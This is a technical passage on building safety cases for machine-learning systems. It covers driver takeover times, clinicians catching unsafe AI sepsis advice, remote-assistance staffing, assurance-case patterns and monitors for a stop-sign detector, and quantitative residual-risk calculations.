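- A longer time budget, the time between the request and the point where the system reaches its limit, added 1.35 seconds.

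The last result has a harmless explanation. Drivers who have time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so some who respond slowly could have been faster. This helps explain the much longer times that Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, found without time pressure. They had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitor the system, and then asked them to take over. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and those who were reading were slower and varied more. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for this range rather than the average.

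The average response time is a poor guide because some drivers take far longer than most. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, finds that researchers commonly use a time budget of 7 seconds for distracted drivers. In one experiment it lists, young drivers who were reading needed 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79) when the situation was not urgent. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, as response times often do, about 5% of them would need more than 7 seconds. About 8% of the older drivers in the same experiment, who averaged 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84), would need more than 7 seconds under the same assumption.

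Even a driver who responds within the budget has only just begun to brake or steer. Liang and colleagues therefore define the budget as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has left after taking over to understand the situation and complete the manoeuvre. In the reviewed studies, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But a longer budget is not always better, since drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

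At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers 240 metres in 8.65 seconds, so to give the driver that much warning, the monitor would have to recognise the problem from 240 metres away. Some cars on the road give far less warning. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, engineers drove two cars into situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One car issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Almost nobody could respond in time, so a safety case could not count the driver as a fallback for this failure unless the driver was already watching.

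Most of this evidence comes from driving simulators, and only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Participants in an experiment also know that something is likely to happen. Results from the road can differ. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers, reported by four manufacturers, that took 1.14 seconds on average. A manufacturer that wants to use takeover times in a safety case should measure them in its own car, with ordinary customers, and report the slowest few per cent as well as the average.

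### Doctors who can reject advice

Sepsis is a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat the patient's circulation with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of both. The system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It sorts a patient's condition into one of 750 states and suggests doses for that state.

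Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined its safety using the AMLAS method. With the help of medical experts, they defined four hazardous decisions:

- no vasopressors and little or no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure
- the maximum dose of vasopressors for a patient with high blood pressure
- no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid
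- the maximum dose of fluid for a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid.

Doctors made one of the hazardous decisions at 21,489 (2.2%) of the 984,269 decision points in the hospital records. The AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079, and at 18,929 (1.9%) after the team retrained it with a penalty for these decisions. Some of the doctors' decisions may have been reasonable, for instance if they tolerated low blood pressure in a patient who was otherwise fairly well.

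About 19 in every 1,000 of the retrained system's recommendations would still be hazardous, and a safety case would have to identify who or what stops them. Ordinary software could block all four types of hazardous recommendation, because each is defined by a simple rule about doses and measurements. A doctor is more useful for catching unsafe advice that no rule describes. However, the system learned from doctors' decisions, so both may make mistakes with the same patients. The comparison doesn't test this, because it evaluates doctors and the system separately.

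In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested the combination in a simulated intensive-care ward. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six simulated patients, with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctors chose doses, saw a recommendation and chose again. They then said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically. The researchers had made up all the recommendations, and each doctor saw four that were safe and two that were extreme under- or overdoses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that other doctors agreed with these labels 93% of the time in a pilot test.

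The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who let the advice stand and asked for a senior opinion. A safety case can use the higher figure only if a senior doctor is available and would reject the advice.

Suppose doctors reacted the same way to the retrained AI Clinician. Of 1,000 recommendations, 19 would be hazardous, and the doctors would stop about 16 of them. They would also stop about 284 of the 981 others, making the system needlessly unavailable for 28% of all recommendations. These needless stops are not necessarily harmful, since the doctors then choose the dose themselves, but they remove much of the reason for having the system.

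The detection rate in practice could well be lower than 83%, because the unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was under time pressure, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tried the system on new patients, which may have made them more careful.

Doctors also need information and authority to serve as the fallback. The 19 doctors for whom eye tracking worked looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but no more often at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. A safety case therefore shouldn't assume that doctors will use an explanation to find the error. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to persuade the doctor not to stop the advice. The doctors refused 95% of the time, but two junior doctors gave in and accepted an unsafe dose.

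### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, may partly explain why doctors did not stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations in the simulated ward. The advice also affected the doctors' own prescriptions, which is a further sign of this bias. They changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved towards the recommendation, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it fully), and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. The unsafe doses were farther from what doctors normally give, so the same relative movement produced a larger change. A doctor can therefore reject a dangerous dose and still prescribe more than they would have without seeing it.

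A larger experiment had more favourable results. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment 6,928 patients had received. The system did better than the doctors overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six of these complex decisions, along with the system's imperfect advice in one of three forms.

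Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the advice, they would have been right in only 31.8%. Those who saw less prescriptive advice were right in 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a weak recommendation probably prompted physicians to reconsider the case. The results are evidence that physicians did not simply follow the advice, but even those who did best missed the best treatment in almost 44% of decisions. Measuring automation bias would also require comparing their decisions with what the same physicians would choose without any advice, rather than with the 31.8%.

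The two experiments suggest that intensive-care doctors catch much of the bad advice they see, at least when they are paying attention and can see the patient's details. We can infer little from them about people in other jobs. A remote operator who approves a car's plan from a few seconds of video, for example, has much less independent information than a doctor at the bedside.

### When many vehicles ask at once

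A driverless car can ask a remote operator for help. According to *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), Waymo had about 70 operators on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 23 per 1,000 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies questioned by US senator Ed Markey disclosed how often their operators intervene. The request rate and handling time in the following example are therefore assumptions.

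Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles requests help once every five hours, and an operator needs three minutes per request. The fleet makes 200 requests an hour, which keeps 200 × 3 / 60 = 10 operators busy on average. If 23 are on duty, 13 are free on average. If a power cut then switches off a city's traffic lights, as in the San Francisco outage, and every vehicle requests help ten times as often, handling the requests would take at least 100 operators.

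| Request rate | Requests per hour | Operators needed to keep up | Wait with 23 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | About 10 | Almost none |
| Doubled | 400 | About 20 | Under half a minute on average |
| Tenfold | 2,000 at first | About 100 | About 26 minutes after ten minutes, and an hour after half an hour |

The first two waiting times come from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. It assumes that requests arrive independently at random. With the tenfold rate, about 33 requests arrive every minute, but 23 operators can finish only 7.7. After ten minutes, about 200 vehicles are waiting. The queue then grows more slowly, because a vehicle that is already waiting does not ask again. If the power cut lasts for hours, the wait levels off at:

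wait = N × h / c − T − h

Here N is the number of vehicles, h the handling time, c the number of operators and T the time a vehicle drives between requests. With T now 30 minutes, the wait is 1,000 × 3 / 23 − 30 − 3, or about 97 minutes, and roughly 750 of the 1,000 vehicles are in the queue.

Doubling the staff to 46 operators would still leave a wait of about 32 minutes. Cutting the handling time from three minutes to one would help more, reducing the wait to about 12 minutes. A company could also stop its cars from requesting help in situations they can handle alone. Whichever it chooses, its safety case has to cover the busiest hour as well as the average one, and show that each car can wait safely where it is. A car can wait for an hour if it has pulled over, but not if it has stopped in a junction. The power cut is a common-cause failure because it creates the cars' need for help and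 also makes that help unavailable.

The operator's answer can also be late or wrong. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that the connection delay between car and operator varied by company. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo incident that federal investigators have looked into suggests otherwise. A company that makes this claim should test it by sending its cars unsafe instructions.

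### How far a safety case can rely on people

The best argument for human override is that people can catch failures that nobody listed. Osborne and Hawkins write in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that engineers of conventional systems trust a person to oversee operations and react safely to unexpected events. When they can't rely on a person, they need more confidence that they have understood every hazardous scenario in advance. The sepsis experiments partly support this argument, because the doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses without being given a list of errors to look for.

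The argument against relying on people is that their attention fades when failures become rare. A driver whose car makes a serious mistake every ten minutes will keep watching, but one whose car has made none for a year may not. If so, improving the model makes the driver a worse fallback. The driver also gets less practice at taking over. Zhang and colleagues found that participants in an experiment were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Ordinary drivers may go months without a takeover, so they are usually in the position of participants making their first.

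None of the sepsis or takeover studies described here measured how well people detect failures after months without one. In the simulated ward, each doctor saw two unsafe recommendations in about 45 minutes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that alert people with independent information can catch many serious errors, but it doesn't justify assuming a fixed detection rate for someone who has watched a reliable system for a long time. A legal duty to provide human oversight doesn't make that person more likely to notice a failure.

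A team can still use a person as an additional layer of protection, with an automatic fallback for every failure mode it has listed. If its risk figures assume that the person will catch some failures, it needs a lot of data from realistic conditions. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors catch at least 95% of failures, the team would have to see them catch 59 failures out of 59. If the system fails once in 10,000 hours, that takes about 590,000 hours of supervised operation. The team could stage failures instead, but if it does so often, supervisors will learn to expect them and will be more alert than in normal use.

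## How is each failure mode tied to a response in the written case?

The assurance case has to link each failure mode from the hazard analysis to the monitors and fallbacks in the system's design. A reviewer should be able to pick any failure mode and find what detects it, how the system responds and why that response is enough. Published methods do this with tables or with argument patterns, which are reusable arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system.

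### One claim for each hazardous failure

In stage 6 of the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues give every hazardous failure its own claim that the mitigations address it sufficiently. They support it with two more claims, that mitigations for the failure are in place and that they are sufficient.

A team can show that a mitigation is in place by pointing to a design change, a new safety requirement or a new limit on how the system operates. In one example, an office robot's object detector may fail to detect translucent walls, so the engineers propose a second sensor of a different type. The revised design is evidence that the robot has this sensor, but not that the sensor detects translucent walls, so the case needs a separate claim that the mitigation is sufficient. Otherwise, a team could list a monitor for every failure mode without showing that any of the monitors works.

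In the pattern, the safety analysis report is the evidence that a mitigation is sufficient, while test results enter the case through the system's requirements. If the mitigation is a new safety requirement, the team adds it to the system's other requirements and must later show that the system meets it. A monitor's detection rate and time limit are therefore worth writing as requirements, because the case must then include tests of them.

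After a design change, the team repeats the analysis because a mitigation can introduce new failures. For example, the robot's second sensor might report walls that do not exist and leave the robot stuck in a corridor.

### Leaving the intended domain

Stage 7 covers a system that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) while still operating autonomously. The top claim is that the system remains sufficiently safe. Three other claims support it: the system recognises that it is leaving the ODD, it remains safe during the transition, and it has a strategy for staying safe outside the ODD.

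Recognition is difficult because the system often cannot measure the boundary directly. Suppose a car's ODD sets a maximum rainfall intensity, and the car's rain sensor switches the wipers to their rapid setting at a lower intensity. The car can treat this switch as the boundary and err on the safe side. A drone that can fly in winds below 15 kilometres an hour, with gusts of up to 20, might use a limit of 12. Some boundaries are too vague to replace with a simple limit. A farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow has to decide when sleet has become snow.

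Hawkins and colleagues want the team to examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the system could recognise the boundary too early or too late, misjudge it, or keep its conclusion too briefly or too long. Near the boundary, it may also switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". One remedy is to treat the system as outside for a minimum period, much like the dwell time in a Simplex system.

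For the transitions, the team draws a diagram with four states:

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | State 1: normal operation | State 2: higher risk, should be brief |
| Not operating autonomously | State 3: a person is in control | State 4: a person is in control |

There are twelve possible transitions between these states. Moving from state 1 to state 2 increases the risk. The system should never move from state 3 or 4 to state 2, because it would be starting autonomous operation where nobody has shown it to be safe. Moving from state 1 to state 3 or 4 is safe only if the person takes over successfully and in time. Hawkins and colleagues mention experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering. A ship that steers itself in wide channels, for example, may have to hand control to its crew whenever the channel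 narrows. It can fail by keeping control in a narrow channel or by giving up control in a wide one when the crew is not ready.

The minimum risk strategy sets out what the system does once it is outside its operational design domain (ODD). Often the best option is to return to the ODD. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car can't change extreme weather, so it needs another plan. The usual fallback may also be wrong outside the ODD. A drone that has lost contact with its base might normally land, but if the wind has blown it out to sea, it would land on water.

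Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable under this strategy. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a written record of the basis for accepting the risk, because a car's engineers make this decision while its occupants and other road users bear the risk.

### Masking hazardous outputs

Accurate outputs can also be hazardous, as when the lane-keeping system followed a marking that road workers had removed. Smith and colleagues call this hazard contribution mode "expected and accurate" and provide an argument pattern for it. A team fills in the pattern once for each hazard to which the component could contribute.

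The top claim is that the team has managed the failure mode acceptably. To support it, the team first shows that each of the component's outputs is either not hazardous when accurate or masked by the system once it exceeds a safety threshold. The system can mask an output by ignoring it, disconnecting the component or switching to a different implementation of the same function. The team also argues that it has dealt with each cause of the failure mode, such as training data with no examples of removed markings.

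The masking argument assumes that the system can detect when an output crosses the threshold. In the lane-keeping example, suppose the car must stay at least 0.3 metres from the edge of its lane. The component correctly measures 0.8 metres to the old marking, but the real edge is only 0.1 metres away. A monitor that compares the component's output with the threshold does not react, because 0.8 is above 0.3. To detect the crossing, the car needs another source for the real edge's position, such as a detailed map or the paths of the cars ahead.

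A team that uses the pattern should therefore turn the assumption into a claim and support it with evidence. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that a component's effect on safety often depends on its interactions with other components, which their pattern does not cover.

### Monitoring and response as separate claims

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) addresses fallbacks in deployment, the last of its six stages. The team uses earlier tests to predict how the model's inputs and outputs may go wrong, and records these predictions in an "erroneous behaviour log". The assurance case then has to support the claims that the system monitors these errors sufficiently and responds to them acceptably.

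Both claims also cover the developers' assumptions about the system and its surroundings. For example, if they trained a pedestrian detector for daylight only, the car has to measure the light and hand control to a driver when it gets too dark. The detector may still be working at that point, but the evidence for it no longer applies.

Some responses are less drastic. If a parked van briefly hides a pedestrian, the detector may lose them for a few frames. Since people do not vanish, the car can go on treating the pedestrian as present.

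The AMLAS pattern has one monitoring claim and one response claim for the whole log, whereas SACE has a separate claim for each failure. With the AMLAS pattern, a reviewer may therefore be unable to tell which monitor triggers which response. The team can solve this by adding monitor and response columns to the log.

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote templates for the defence laboratory Dstl. These add a third element, an argument that the parts work together. Lee and colleagues call the templates influential but find their range of claims and evidence limited. The template for safety monitors (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) divides the case for a machine-learning sensor into claims about the sensor, the guards that monitor it and the recovery actions. The case must also justify, in a side claim, that these three together make the system safe.

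An environment guard checks the operating conditions, a health guard checks the model itself, and a behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set bounds. One health guard makes small changes to the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. If the model gives the same answer for 90 of 100 altered images, the confidence score is 0.9. This check would not work as an environment guard, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every version of an unfamiliar image.

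The side claim requires analyzing what the sensor and its guards share. If they use the same data stream, one fault can disable them all. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But all five may miss an object that was absent from all of their training data.

The template also lists defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and possible remedies. For example, a guard may take too long to complete its checks, or an overzealous guard may make the wider system unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues do not develop the part about recovery actions because recovery uses conventional software, which engineers know how to assure. Assuring the software shows that it performs an action correctly, but a separate argument is needed to show that the action, such as stopping in a lane with moving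 traffic, is safe.

### A table for a driverless train

Schnitzer and colleagues use a table in place of a diagram. Each row joins an AI safety concern to a stage of the system's life cycle, a verifiable requirement and a measure that provides the evidence. A verifiable requirement is one that is clearly either met or not met. They filled in ten rows for the track detector of a driverless regional train, covering three concerns. Four of the rows, slightly simplified, are:

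| Concern | Life-cycle stage | Verifiable requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Data preparation | An inspector has reviewed more than x% of the labels | Manual checks of a sample |
| Inaccurate labels | Data preparation | Training with inaccurate labels changes performance by at most ε₁ | Train the model on both kinds of label and compare |
| Problems with synthetic data | Data preparation | Performance on real and synthetic images differs by at most ε₂ | Test on both kinds of image |
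| Lack of robustness | Modelling | Performance under each condition i in the ODD is at least vᵢ | Test on altered images |

Performance here means how well the predicted track overlaps with the true track. The threshold vᵢ can differ between conditions, depending on how likely and severe each is.

A requirement can be a written argument instead of a number. According to the train's risk analysis, an attack on the detector using manipulated images is very unlikely. The corresponding requirement is a written argument that the detector doesn't need to be robust to such attacks, approved by experts in safety, AI and railways.

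The case study shows that vague concerns can become requirements that a reviewer can check, but it gives no values for x, ε and v, so it does not establish that the train meets them. Schnitzer and colleagues leave those values to a team of experts and state that the method does not estimate the probability of harm.

The table also has no column for what the train does during a journey. Suppose the detector falls below its threshold when there are droplets on the lens. The engineers would first try to improve the detector. If that failed, the train would need a way to detect droplets and a way to respond, such as slowing down, and the table would need a column for each.

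### A complete case: SMIRK

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code and a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. They kept the ODD very small: a rural road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case consists of 34 items of the kinds AMLAS prescribes.

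SMIRK works as follows:

1. A radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than 4 seconds, which is up to 78 metres away at top speed.
2. A neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian.
3. If it does, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. Simple rules check whether the detection is plausible. For example, pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

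The team identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). Either can be fatal, but the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and has no chance to counteract ghost braking. The out-of-distribution (OOD) check in step 3 is meant to prevent ghost braking.

The argument for the check links this hazard to a requirement that the component reject false detections unlike the training data. To implement the requirement, the autoencoder compresses each image to 1,024 numbers and rebuilds it. If the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, the system rejects the detection and does not brake. It then keeps rejecting that object for the rest of the encounter, a policy the team calls "once an anomaly, always an anomaly".

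The team set the threshold so that the check rejects roughly as many validation images as there are outliers in the validation set. This is weak support because, if there are 60 outliers, the check rejects about 60 images but not necessarily the outliers.

System tests provide further evidence. In 13 scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid is on a collision course and the car must not brake. The team selected these from 324 combinations of position, speed and other factors, so that every pair of values occurs at least once. In another 25 scenarios, selected from 2,430 combinations, the car must brake for a pedestrian. The team also planned a second version of each scenario with all numbers randomly changed by up to 10%.

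Scores for single images can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In one image, the network found the pedestrian but drew a box that overlapped only 30% with the true one. This counts as a false detection, although braking would have been correct.

The plain shapes are a poor substitute for the animals and traffic cones that might cause ghost braking on a real road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of such negative examples. They also found the autoencoder highly unreliable on close-up images, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away, and an object that first appears closer gets no OOD check.

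The check can also make the other hazard worse. A pedestrian in unusual clothing might look like an anomaly at 60 metres, and the system would then keep rejecting them as they came into clearer view. The pedestrian scenarios can reveal this only for the few types of people in the simulator.

SMIRK does not monitor for missed pedestrians, because steps 3 and 4 run only after the network has reported a pedestrian. The radar still detects an object in the car's path, but the car does not brake for it, so the fallback is the driver. Relying on the driver is a reasonable argument for a system that assists an attentive driver, but it would not work for a driverless car.

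### A link table for the stop-sign component

The table below links seven failure modes of the stop-sign component to responses. The example car is driverless and also has a stored map and a lidar. The entries are illustrative, and the evidence column lists the tests a team would have to run.

| Failure mode | Hazard | Detector | Response | End state | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
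| Missed sign | Car enters the junction without stopping | Map shows a stop line, component reports no sign | Brake for the line on the map | Stopped at the line | Track tests with covered signs | Signs newer than the map |
| False sign | Car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind | Map shows no junction nearby | Slow down slightly, do not stop | Driving on at lower speed | Recorded drives past advertising boards | False signs at real junctions |
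| Wrong class: stop sign read as give-way sign | Car rolls over the line | Second model that uses only the sign's outline | Treat it as a stop sign | Stopped at the line | Images of dirty and faded signs | Outline hidden by a branch |
| Late detection | Car stops beyond the line | Distance left is too short for gentle braking | Brake hard | Stopped at the line | Track tests on dry and wet roads | Too late even for hard braking |
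| Wrong position | Car stops in the wrong place | Camera and lidar give different distances | Stop for the nearer position, then creep forward | Stopped just before the line | Measured distances to real signs | Sign meant for another road |
| Flickering detection | Car begins to brake, then releases | Sign disappears between frames | Remember the sign until the car has passed it | Stopped at the line | Recorded drives behind lorries | Car remembers false signs too |
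| Unknown error | Any of the above | None | Lower speed at every junction | Slower approach, shorter braking distance | Count of unlisted errors in road trials | Errors that are dangerous even at low speed |

Each row contains one link, so reading down the columns reveals weaknesses that no single row shows. For example, the car relies on the map to detect both missed signs and false signs, so an outdated map weakens both links. Someone also needs to be responsible for each gap. Better training data might close some gaps, and a narrower ODD might close others. The rest count toward the remaining risk.

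### One row as a GSN fragment

The five-node case for the stop-sign component contained an undeveloped goal, G2. The first row of the table, combined with the SACE pattern, can replace its hollow diamond:

- G2, a rectangle: "The car handles missed stop signs acceptably."
- C2, a rounded box beside G2: "Speeds of up to 50 kilometres an hour."
- G3, a rectangle under G2: "Mitigations for missed signs are in place."
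- Sn1, a circle under G3: the design of the map check and the braking function.
- G4, a rectangle under G2: "These mitigations are sufficient."
- G5, a rectangle under G4: "The map check flags a missed sign at least 39 metres before the line."
- Sn2, a circle under G5: results from recorded drives in which testers deleted the component's detections.
- G6, a rectangle under G4: "After a flag, the car stops at the line."
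- Sn3, a circle under G6: results of the track tests with covered signs.
- G7, a rectangle with a hollow diamond, under G4: "The map and the component rarely miss the same sign."

The 39 metres in G5 are the 32 metres needed for gentle braking plus the 7 metres the car covers in the half second before the brakes act.

G7 comes from the "remaining gap" column. The claim is hard to prove, but it needs evidence and should not be drawn as an oval, the symbol for an assumption, because roadworks could easily make it false. A temporary stop sign is not on the map, and if it stands on a low trailer, the component may not recognise it either.

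### One failure mode, two responses

G5 and G6 cover only missed signs that the car notices early. Sometimes the car notices a missed sign later, for instance if a vehicle ahead was hiding it from the lidar. The right response then depends on how much road is left. The following distances are for a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road, with a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared under gentle braking and 8 under hard braking.

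| Distance to the line | Response | End state |
|---|---|---|
| 39 metres or more | Brake gently | Stopped at the line |
| 19 to 39 metres | Brake hard | Stopped at the line, but a car behind may hit it |
| Less than 19 metres | Brake hard | Stopped beyond the line, possibly in the junction |

The two upper rows need separate claims of sufficiency because their evidence differs. For gentle braking, the main question is whether the monitor is fast enough. For hard braking, the team must also consider the traffic behind and the state of the road. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 26 metres instead of 19.

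In the last row, braking no longer prevents the hazard. Driving on may even be safer than stopping in the middle of the junction, but only if the car can detect that the crossing road is clear. The team can make this situation rarer by lowering the car's speed, since at 30 kilometres an hour it needs only about 9 metres for an emergency stop.

### Two failure modes with conflicting responses

The safe response is to stop if the car may have missed a stop sign, and to keep going if it may have detected a false one. The car cannot always distinguish these two cases. Suppose the component reports a stop sign in half of the frames on a road for which the map has no data. It may be missing a real sign in the other half, or sometimes misclassifying an advertising board as a sign.

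Separate claims for each failure mode can hide this conflict. One engineer might write "if in doubt, brake" in the row for missed signs, and another "if in doubt, do not brake" in the row for false signs. Each response could be sufficient for its own failure mode, but the car cannot do both.

One solution is to share a response that postpones the decision. If the car is 80 metres from the possible sign and continues at 50 kilometres an hour, it has about three seconds before it must begin to brake gently. If it first slows to 30, it has almost seven seconds, because it covers the distance more slowly and can start its final braking 16 metres from the line instead of 39. The images it captures in the extra time may settle the question.

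If they do not, the team needs a rule for which error to risk. SMIRK does not brake when in doubt, because a driver is there to brake and because SMIRK can only brake with full force. A driverless car has no such backup, but it can brake gently. From 30 kilometres an hour, a needless stop is usually less dangerous than driving through a junction without stopping, so the rule could be to stop when in doubt. The claims for both failure modes should refer to this rule, and the claim for false signs has to include evidence that needless stops are safe enough.

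## How much risk does a fallback remove?

A fallback removes risk only if a monitor flags the wrong prediction and the fallback then works. If the monitor flags 30% of missed stop signs and the fallback succeeds in 90% of those cases, the car handles 27% of the misses. Whether that is enough depends on how often the component misses signs, how often it operates in untested conditions, and how much risk is acceptable.

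Kläs and colleagues combine most of these figures to calculate the stop-sign component's risk, which is the probability that it misses a stop sign and gives no warning. This differs from the probability of a collision, because not every miss leads to one.

### Misses in testing

The target is a risk below 0.002, shown with 99.99% confidence. An analysis of the whole car, such as a fault tree, would supply this figure. Suppose first that the car never leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the public streets of Germany, and has no monitor. The risk is then s, the probability that the model misses the sign in an image that contains one.

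The team tests the model on 100,000 images with stop signs. Missing 200 signs would match the target rate of 0.002 exactly, but a somewhat worse model could also do this by luck. To reach 99.99% confidence, the model must miss fewer than 149 signs. A model with a true miss rate of 0.002 or more would do this well in only about one test in 10,000.

The amount of testing needed depends strongly on the required confidence. If the model missed no signs, about 550 images would be enough to support the target with 67% confidence, compared with about 4,600 for 99.99%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that ISO 21448 sets no confidence level and uses 67% in its own example. They warn that if a team lowers the level without a good reason, others may see this as negligence.

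### Use outside the design domain

Cars cross borders, and towns put up signs of new designs. Let o be the probability that the component is operating outside its ODD. Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails there, because the possible conditions are endless and nobody can test a representative sample of them. This gives:

risk = s(1 − o) + o

A team can estimate o from records of where similar cars have driven, from how often sign designs have changed and from expert judgement. The estimate rises with time, as streets and signs change. For their example, Kläs and colleagues use 0.0005, or one sign in 2,000. The highest acceptable miss rate is then:

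s = (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

Use outside the ODD takes up a quarter of the target, so a test with 100,000 images can allow only about 105 misses instead of 149. The team cannot reduce the share taken up by use outside the ODD by making the model better at recognising German signs.

### Runtime detection

Now the team adds a monitor that detects a share d of the misses within the ODD:

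risk = s(1 − o)(1 − d) + o

(Kläs and colleagues write 1 − o − d in place of the product, which changes the result by less than one in a million.)

To estimate d, the team runs the monitor on the images the model got wrong. With a miss rate of about 0.002, there are about 200 of these. If the monitor detects 85 of them, the observed detection rate is 0.425, but at 99.99% confidence this result supports a rate of only 0.30. With d = 0.30, the acceptable miss rate rises from 0.0015 to 0.0021.

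This limit applies to the upper bound on the miss rate, so the rate in the test has to be lower. A model that missed 200 of 100,000 signs could have a true miss rate of up to about 0.0026 at the required confidence. Even with the monitor, the risk would be about 0.0023, which is above the target. With the monitor, the team could accept about 160 misses per 100,000 images, about 55 more than without it.

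Confidence also drops slightly when a calculation combines several bounds. If the bounds on s and d each hold with 99.99% confidence, the team can claim only 99.98% confidence that both hold.

### Labelling errors

All these figures assume that the labels on the test images are correct. A person labelling images may overlook a sign behind a branch, and if the model overlooks it too, the test counts the model's answer as right. Images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the model as well, so Kläs and colleagues pessimistically treat every labelling error as a miss that the test didn't count, and add the labelling error rate to the measured miss rate.

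A team can estimate the rate of labelling errors by having several people label the same images. If that rate is 0.001, the number of misses allowed in the simplest case, without a monitor or use outside the ODD, falls from 149 to 64. When the monitor and use outside the ODD are both included, the acceptable measured miss rate falls from 0.0021 to 0.0011. Labelling errors therefore lower the acceptable miss rate by more than the monitor raises it, and correcting labels may be a better use of the team's effort than improving the monitor.

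Even a limit of 0.0011 may be too high, because it assumes that the monitor also catches 30% of the uncounted misses. Nobody has measured whether it does, because nobody knows which images those misses are. If the monitor catches none of them, the limit is about 0.0007.

### Adding the fallback's success rate

Kläs and colleagues leave the response to a warning to the rest of the car, so their calculation treats every detected failure as handled. To include the fallback, a team can add r, the probability that the car responds successfully once the monitor has flagged a miss:

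risk = s(1 − o)(1 − dr) + o

The table shows the acceptable miss rate for several values of r, with o = 0.0005, d = 0.30 and perfect labels.

| Fallback success r | Acceptable miss rate s | Approximate misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every flagged miss handled) | 0.00214 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 0.00206 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 0.00177 | 130 |
| 0 (no working fallback) | 0.00150 | 105 |

A fallback that works only half the time loses more than half of the monitor's benefit. If a team assumes that r is 1 and accepts a miss rate of 0.00214, but r is really 0.5, the risk is about 0.0023 instead of 0.002.

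Like the detection rate, r needs a lower bound from tests. If the car succeeds in all 20 of 20 track tests, the lower bound is only 0.63 at 99.99% confidence. A lower bound of 0.9 would require 88 successes in 88 tests, and 0.99 would require 917 in 917.

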